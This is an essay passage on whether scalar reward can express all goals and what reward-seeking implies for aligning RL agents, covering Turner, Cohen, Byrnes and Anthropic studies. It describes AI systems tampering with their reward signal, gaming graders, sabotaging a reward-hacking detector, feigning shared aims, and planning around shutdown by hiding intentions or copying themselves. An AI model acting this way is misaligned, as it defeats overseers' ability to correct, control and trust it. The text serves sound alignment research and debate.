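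Some aversion to risk works in the same way. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a reliable 5 points to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth more on average. An agent that starts with no points has this preference if it values its total by the square root, because the 5 points are then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. If it already has 100 points, it prefers the gamble, which is now worth 10.268, compared with 10.247 for the reliable 5 points. This isn't irrational, since people with savings can afford risks that others can't. To express this kind of preference, the reward only has to depend on the running total.

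### Goals that memory can't repair

Other attitudes to risk violate independence. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan point to the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In the usual version, many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of them prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so under independence the preference shouldn't change.

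One can defend these people by saying that certainty is worth something to them. Other violations are harder to defend, such as valuing a gamble at its average minus three times its variance. An agent that did this would value a coin toss for 0 or 1 at $0.5 - 0.75 = -0.25$ and a sure 0 at 0, so it would turn down a chance of winning 1 with no risk of loss. Bowling and colleagues also separate people's goals from how they pursue them, so irrational choices don't by themselves refute the reward hypothesis.

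Limits on an average also violate independence. Suppose a forager wants as much food as possible while keeping its average risk at or below 1 unit a day. A distant field gives 10 units of food at a risk of 2, a nearby field gives 3 at a risk of 1, and staying at home gives nothing at no risk. The forager prefers the nearby field because the distant one exceeds the limit. But if a coin toss keeps it at home half the time, the distant field gives an average of 5 units of food at an average risk of 1, while the nearby field gives only 1.5 units, so its preference reverses. Its best policy is to toss the coin, going to the distant field on heads and staying at home on tails. No single-number reward can make that policy better than both of its parts, because the value of the mixture is the average of their values.

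Bowling and colleagues find this kind of goal hard to accept. Once the coin has come up heads, the forager takes a risk it would otherwise refuse, justified only by the quiet day it would have had on tails. They think the right way to continue shouldn't depend on pasts that never happened. Their objection is convincing for one forager on one day, but less so for a company that limits the average accident rate across a thousand vehicles, because the safe trips actually happen. However, the company could then record actual accidents and penalise any excess, which requires only a single number and memory.

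Strict priorities satisfy independence but violate continuity. If an agent must never accept even a tiny extra chance of disaster, then no gamble between a fast trip and a disaster is exactly as good as a slow, safe trip. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, prove that such a goal needs two numbers. The agent first compares the chances of avoiding disaster and considers ordinary reward only when those chances are equal. Unlike the forager, it never needs to choose at random.

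Taken literally, a rule like this would forbid almost every car journey, because no journey could justify even a one-in-a-billion risk. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals with no trade-offs may be less common in practice, and that one number may be enough in a known environment. For example, if the chances of disaster under any two policies are either equal or at least 1 in 1,000 apart, and ordinary rewards differ by at most 10 points, a penalty of more than 10,000 points for a disaster gives the same ranking as the rule. Where differences in risk can be arbitrarily small, any fixed penalty will sometimes rank a faster, riskier policy above a safer one.

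Completeness may be the most doubtful condition as a description of people. *Three Dogmas* uses the example of happiness and justice, which some philosophers think have no common measure. Sutton would say that a person who chooses between them shows that she could compare them. But she might choose without finding either option better. If she were indifferent, a small improvement to one option should settle the choice, but in hard choices it often doesn't.

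Abel and colleagues want RL researchers to know what they assume when they use reward and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, without giving reward up. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, develop this idea by treating reward as one "goal language" among several. They list constraints, strict priorities and some formulas of logic as more expressive than Markov reward. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), vector rewards are also more expressive, since a suitable list of rewards can pick out any set of policies that never act at random. Markov reward has the advantage of making calculation easy, because an agent can work out the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Ease of use can matter even between goals that mean nearly the same thing. Abel and Ho note that "cook at home more" is a better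 starting point for a plan than "eat out less".

### Do animals have a single reward?

Vamplew and his co-authors argue that animals have no single reward. They have separate drives for food, water, company and sex, and even the drive for salt involves taste receptors, signals from the gut and detectors in the blood. One region at the front of the brain may represent values on something like a common scale, but the value it gives each thing keeps changing. Food, for example, is worth more to an animal when it is hungry.

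Changing exchange rates don't rule out a single number, because the number can depend on how hungry the animal is. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), who criticise scalar reward in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, concede this. They object instead that some drives act as limits, such as an animal's need to keep its temperature within a safe range, and argue that goals of this kind violate independence. But the temperature limit applies to the animal's actual temperature, not to an average as the forager's limit did. The animal dies if its temperature goes too high or too low, and a single number can penalise dying.

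Hamidi and Deacon also say that completeness fails because evolution produces organisms, such as grass and grasshoppers, that have no common ranking. Their argument is about comparing organisms, so it doesn't show whether a grasshopper's own preferences are complete.

Their evidence about how brains learn is stronger. They cite a 2024 study in which individual dopamine neurons signalled errors about different features of a situation, whereas in the standard account they all send the same number. They also cite simulations in which agents with several competing "selves" did better in complex, changing environments than agents with one reward. This evidence supports Byrnes's view that brains learn from many signals. It doesn't show that an animal's overall goal can't be expressed as one number, because a brain could use many signals to pursue one goal.

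### How much this matters to the 2021 claim

None of this refutes the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which requires only that maximising some rewards takes intelligence, not that a reward can express every goal. Abel and colleagues noted this difference in 2021. They proved results about which behaviour a reward can specify, and left for later work the question of whether reward can produce the right attributes of cognition.

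The limits on reward are a bigger problem for the argument that solving RL would solve AI. That argument fails for any goal that breaks one of the first four conditions, unless one dismisses the goal as irrational.

Vamplew and his co-authors also accept that a single measure could lead to many objectives. Evolution selects only for reproduction, they say, but it has produced animals with many separate drives. An artificial agent maximising one number might likewise develop its own internal list of rewards. But it would have to change its internal structure to do so, and they think engineers would do better to build the list in from the start.

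## What the hypothesis implies for aligning agents trained on reward

The 2021 paper suggests that the choice of reward matters little, because almost any reward in a rich environment leads to high ability. If so, that would help anyone trying to build a general agent, but it would be a problem for alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, because an agent's ability would not show whether its reward was the right one. A robot rewarded for collecting pebbles and a kitchen robot might both learn chemistry and negotiation, and their designers would see equally impressive progress.

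Vamplew and his co-authors note that the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. They are concerned that "Reward is enough" calls for general AI but doesn't acknowledge safety or ethics, or suggest which reward would suit an agent that has to live among people.

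The 2021 paper lists bluffing and hiding information among the abilities that reward can produce, but treats them only as social skills. Vamplew and his co-authors give the example of software that trades a household's solar power. Bluffing in its bids might earn the software more reward, but other households on the grid would have good reason to object.

This objection holds only if the reward-is-enough hypothesis is largely right, because a pebble collector that never became capable would be harmless. It therefore doesn't count against the hypothesis. The objection also requires the finished agent to go on maximising without limit, and whether it would depends on what "reward maximiser" means.

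### Selected for reward, or wanting it

The phrase "maximising reward" can describe a system that training has selected because it gets a lot of reward, or a system that wants reward. Suppose a person trains a kitchen robot by pressing a button whenever it clears a plate. The robot might end up wanting clean plates or wanting button presses. Nobody could tell which from its behaviour until it had a chance to press the button itself.

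The alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people wrongly slide from the first meaning to the second. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. He doesn't expect RL to produce many agents like that, and his reason is the way the training works. In the simplest version of the algorithms he has in mind, each action changes the agent's network by

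$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid H_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers, $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid H_t)$ is the probability the network gave to the action it took, $G_t$ is the return that followed, and $\beta$ is a small step size. A high return makes the action more likely in similar situations. The reward affects only the size and direction of the adjustment. The network doesn't have to observe the reward, and nothing in the formula makes reward its goal.

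Turner's example is a robot that is rewarded with a button press when it puts rubbish in a bin. Its network is processing rubbish and bins when it is rewarded, so training strengthens its tendency to spot rubbish and throw it away. The robot may later learn that the button controls its training, but by then it has no habit of seeking button presses. It may also foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish where it is. If it wants a tidy room, that is a reason not to press the button. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason.

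Turner argues that selecting for reward need not produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably comes with it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects just as much as agents that seek reward.

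Commenters on the essay pointed out that this works only while the reward matches the task. Suppose a faulty grader rewards a wrong answer instead of the right one in 2 of every 100 exercises. An agent that always gives the right answer scores 98. An agent that works out which answers the grader rewards scores 100, so training favours it. Real graders have faults like this, so it is risky to rely on the reward matching the task.

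Turner also limited his claim to algorithms that adjust a policy directly from reward without a model of the world, and said he had not yet analysed what happens when RL starts from a pretrained language model. RL now usually starts from such a model, which matters because the model has been trained on text about reward before it receives any. By December 2025 Turner accepted that this made reward-seeking more likely than he had thought, though he still predicted that it would not arise spontaneously from ordinary RL.

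The reward-is-enough hypothesis requires only the first meaning. A squirrel's memory can help maximise satiation whether the squirrel cares about satiation or about nuts. When a commenter made this point to Turner, who had criticised the 2021 paper, he agreed that he had partly misread the paper.

The learning conjecture comes closer to the second meaning. In the 2021 paper, the agent observes its reward and keeps learning throughout a long stream of experience. Such an agent could form theories about where its reward comes from and act on them.

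### Why an agent might seize its own reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent of this kind. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box whose screen shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. The box removes the problem of choosing a good reward, because its number is always right. A camera reads the screen and sends the number to the agent as its reward.

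The agent can explain its past rewards as depending on either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. These numbers have always matched, so past observations favour neither explanation. But the agent can test them by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera.

Suppose the agent normally gets 0.6 per step, gives the camera explanation a 10% chance, and would lose one step's reward by running the test. If the camera explanation is right, the card will raise its reward by 0.4 on every later step. The expected gain is 0.04 per remaining step, which adds up to more than the 0.6 lost if more than 15 steps remain. An agent planning over years would run the test, but one that cared only about the next few steps would not, which is why Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sighted agents as a possible remedy.

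If the card works, the agent has a reason to keep it there permanently, and anyone who might remove it is an obstacle. Cohen expects a sufficiently powerful agent to use all the energy it can get to protect its reward, which would leave people without the energy to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced RL agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

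The conclusion depends on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022):

- The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
- It has no strong built-in bias against the idea that reward comes from the physical signal.
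- It can test that idea cheaply.
- If no theoretical argument rules out taking control of the signal, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including the people trying to stop it.

Turner's rubbish robot violates the assumption about bias because, in Cohen's terms, it is certain that reward comes from putting rubbish in bins. Cohen accepts that such agents can exist. An agent that has only ever played chess would probably believe that reward comes from winning, because a world consisting of a chessboard is much simpler than one containing a computer that simulates a chessboard. But he thinks agents that do useful work in the real world will have to be more open-minded about where reward comes from.

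Cohen also replies to Turner. His example is an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. It can't know in advance what scores points, so to do well it has to watch the score, guess what raises it, and test its guesses. Cohen argues that such an agent would do the same outside games. People seldom chase reward for its own sake, but he thinks they are poor models of a pure reward learner because they have inborn drives as well as learned ones.

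The video-game argument shows that a very capable agent must be able to work out what earns reward, but not that it would prefer a faked score to a real win. A person who watches the score to learn the rules may have no interest in a broken scoreboard that always shows the maximum. Cohen's conclusion follows if the agent, like his idealised one, chooses the actions it predicts will earn the most reward. Turner's follows if training gives the agent goals close to the task before it understands its reward, and the agent then protects those goals. How developers train a real system determines which of these agents it resembles.

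If Cohen is right, a better reward won't solve the problem, because an agent can tamper with even a reward that perfectly measures what we want. Replacing the single number with a list of rewards won't solve it either, because an agent can tamper with a list too.

### What trained models do

Reward hacking means scoring high on the given reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading, in which an agent tampers with how its reward is measured, as a special case of reward hacking. Designers can fix a loophole by writing a better reward, but to prevent wireheading they must build systems in which the agent can't gain control of its reward signal. The paper adds that there were still few demonstrations of wireheading.

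Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for reward tampering in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a language model on tasks it could game, first by flattery and later by more blatant cheating, and then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model changed the code in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials. This fits Turner's prediction better than Cohen's, but the model was far weaker than the agents Cohen has in mind.

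In November 2025 Anthropic researchers published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by RL in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that had earned it no reward, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and cooperating with malicious users. When they asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

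A simple desire for reward doesn't explain the sabotage, since sabotage had never been rewarded. The study's most informative result was that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated and was rewarded much as before. This supports Turner's view that what a system learns from reward depends on what it was doing, and in some sense thinking, when the reward arrived. The result is less reassuring than his example of the rubbish robot, because the model in this study learned something bad.

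A model that cheats may want reward, or it may only have learned shortcuts that used to earn it. Cohen would expect an agent that wants a high score in an unfamiliar game to put much of its effort into finding out how it will be scored. But an agent in an evaluation might also do this because the task is unclear and the scoring rules reveal what the evaluator wants. Separating the two motives would require Turner's test, which offers the agent a choice between a high score and a finished task. Good behaviour in an evaluation is also less reassuring if a model can tell when it is being tested, because a model that wanted a high score would then have a reason to behave well.

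### Rewards that users adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton repeat that maximising a single simple reward signal may be enough to produce broad ability. But they now add that such an agent doesn't seem to meet the need for an AI that users can steer towards whatever behaviour they want. This goes some way towards accepting the objection Vamplew and his co-authors raised three years earlier.

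They propose to build rewards from measurements of the world, such as costs, exam results or energy use, and to let the user's goal decide which measurements count. A neural network would take in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment, and output a single number. For a user who asked to get fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. For one who wanted to learn Spanish, it might be the user's exam results. The user would also say how satisfied she was, and her feedback would adjust the network. One can write the scheme as two nested problems:

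$$\max_{\phi}\; F(\pi_\phi), \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(t)\Big]$$

The agent finds the policy $\pi_\phi$ that earns the most reward under the network's current settings $\phi$, and the feedback adjusts $\phi$ towards policies that increase the user's satisfaction, $F$. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a great deal of learning.

Silver and Sutton suggest that if people showed concern about a paperclip maximiser, the system could change the reward before paperclip production used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games them, and they admit that this approach doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

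Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of RL agents like these, but thinks the plan for controlling them would fail. His first objection is that an agent could improve the measurements it is rewarded for in ways the user doesn't want. An agent rewarded for a user's steps could force her to exercise, or take her step counter and attach it to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for her sleep could drug her.

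The user would object, and the feedback is meant to register her objection. Byrnes accepts that this kind of correction works well today. When an agent does something its developers dislike, they switch it off, change the reward and train it again. But an agent that plans well enough will plan around being switched off, as it would any other obstacle. It might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. The method would therefore produce better and better results for years before it failed, and developers would learn little about the failure from the early successes.

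Cohen's argument also applies to user feedback. He told the podcast Hear This Idea that an assistant trained on hearing its user say "perfect, that's great" might learn to control what its microphone picks up. A measure of satisfaction has to reach the agent through some physical channel, so adding user feedback gives the agent another channel to tamper with.

Byrnes's next point applies even if the agent doesn't want reward. An agent that plans ahead judges its plans with its value function, the learned prediction of future reward, and in a new situation that prediction can differ from the actual reward. Many people refuse an addictive drug that they would find highly rewarding, and some take medicine to block its effects. From the reward designer's point of view, these people are overriding the reward. Reward would correct the value function after the agent had carried out a bad plan, but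 that is too late if the agent has already copied itself to other computers or edited its reward.

Byrnes expects these agents to be callous by default. A person with no social instincts who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream learns that queueing gets you ice cream, but doesn't feel that she ought to queue too. Most people do feel this to some degree, which Byrnes attributes to rewards built into the human brain that nobody yet understands. Language models pick up some human decency by imitating human text, so he counts their friendliness as modest evidence that they are safe. An agent that learned mainly from heart rates and exam results wouldn't have that source of decency. Byrnes admits that he has no solution either, after years of work on the problem.

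Aligning these agents depends largely on whether people learn to give them reliable goals before the agents can resist correction. Silver and Sutton's plan works only if people notice a bad reward while they can still change it. Byrnes's prediction of callousness is less certain than his point about correction, because a designer could start with a language model and then have it learn from experience, as most developers now do. But Sutton rejects starting with a language model, and an agent built the way he prefers would be the kind that worries Byrnes most.

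Silver has endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which Byrnes welcomes but finds hard to reconcile with the essay. Sutton is less worried about people losing control. In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he argued that digital or augmented intelligence will inevitably succeed humanity. His reasons were that no one can make all of humanity act together, that researchers will eventually build minds beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings gain resources and power over time. He denies that he hopes for human extinction, and Byrnes believes him.
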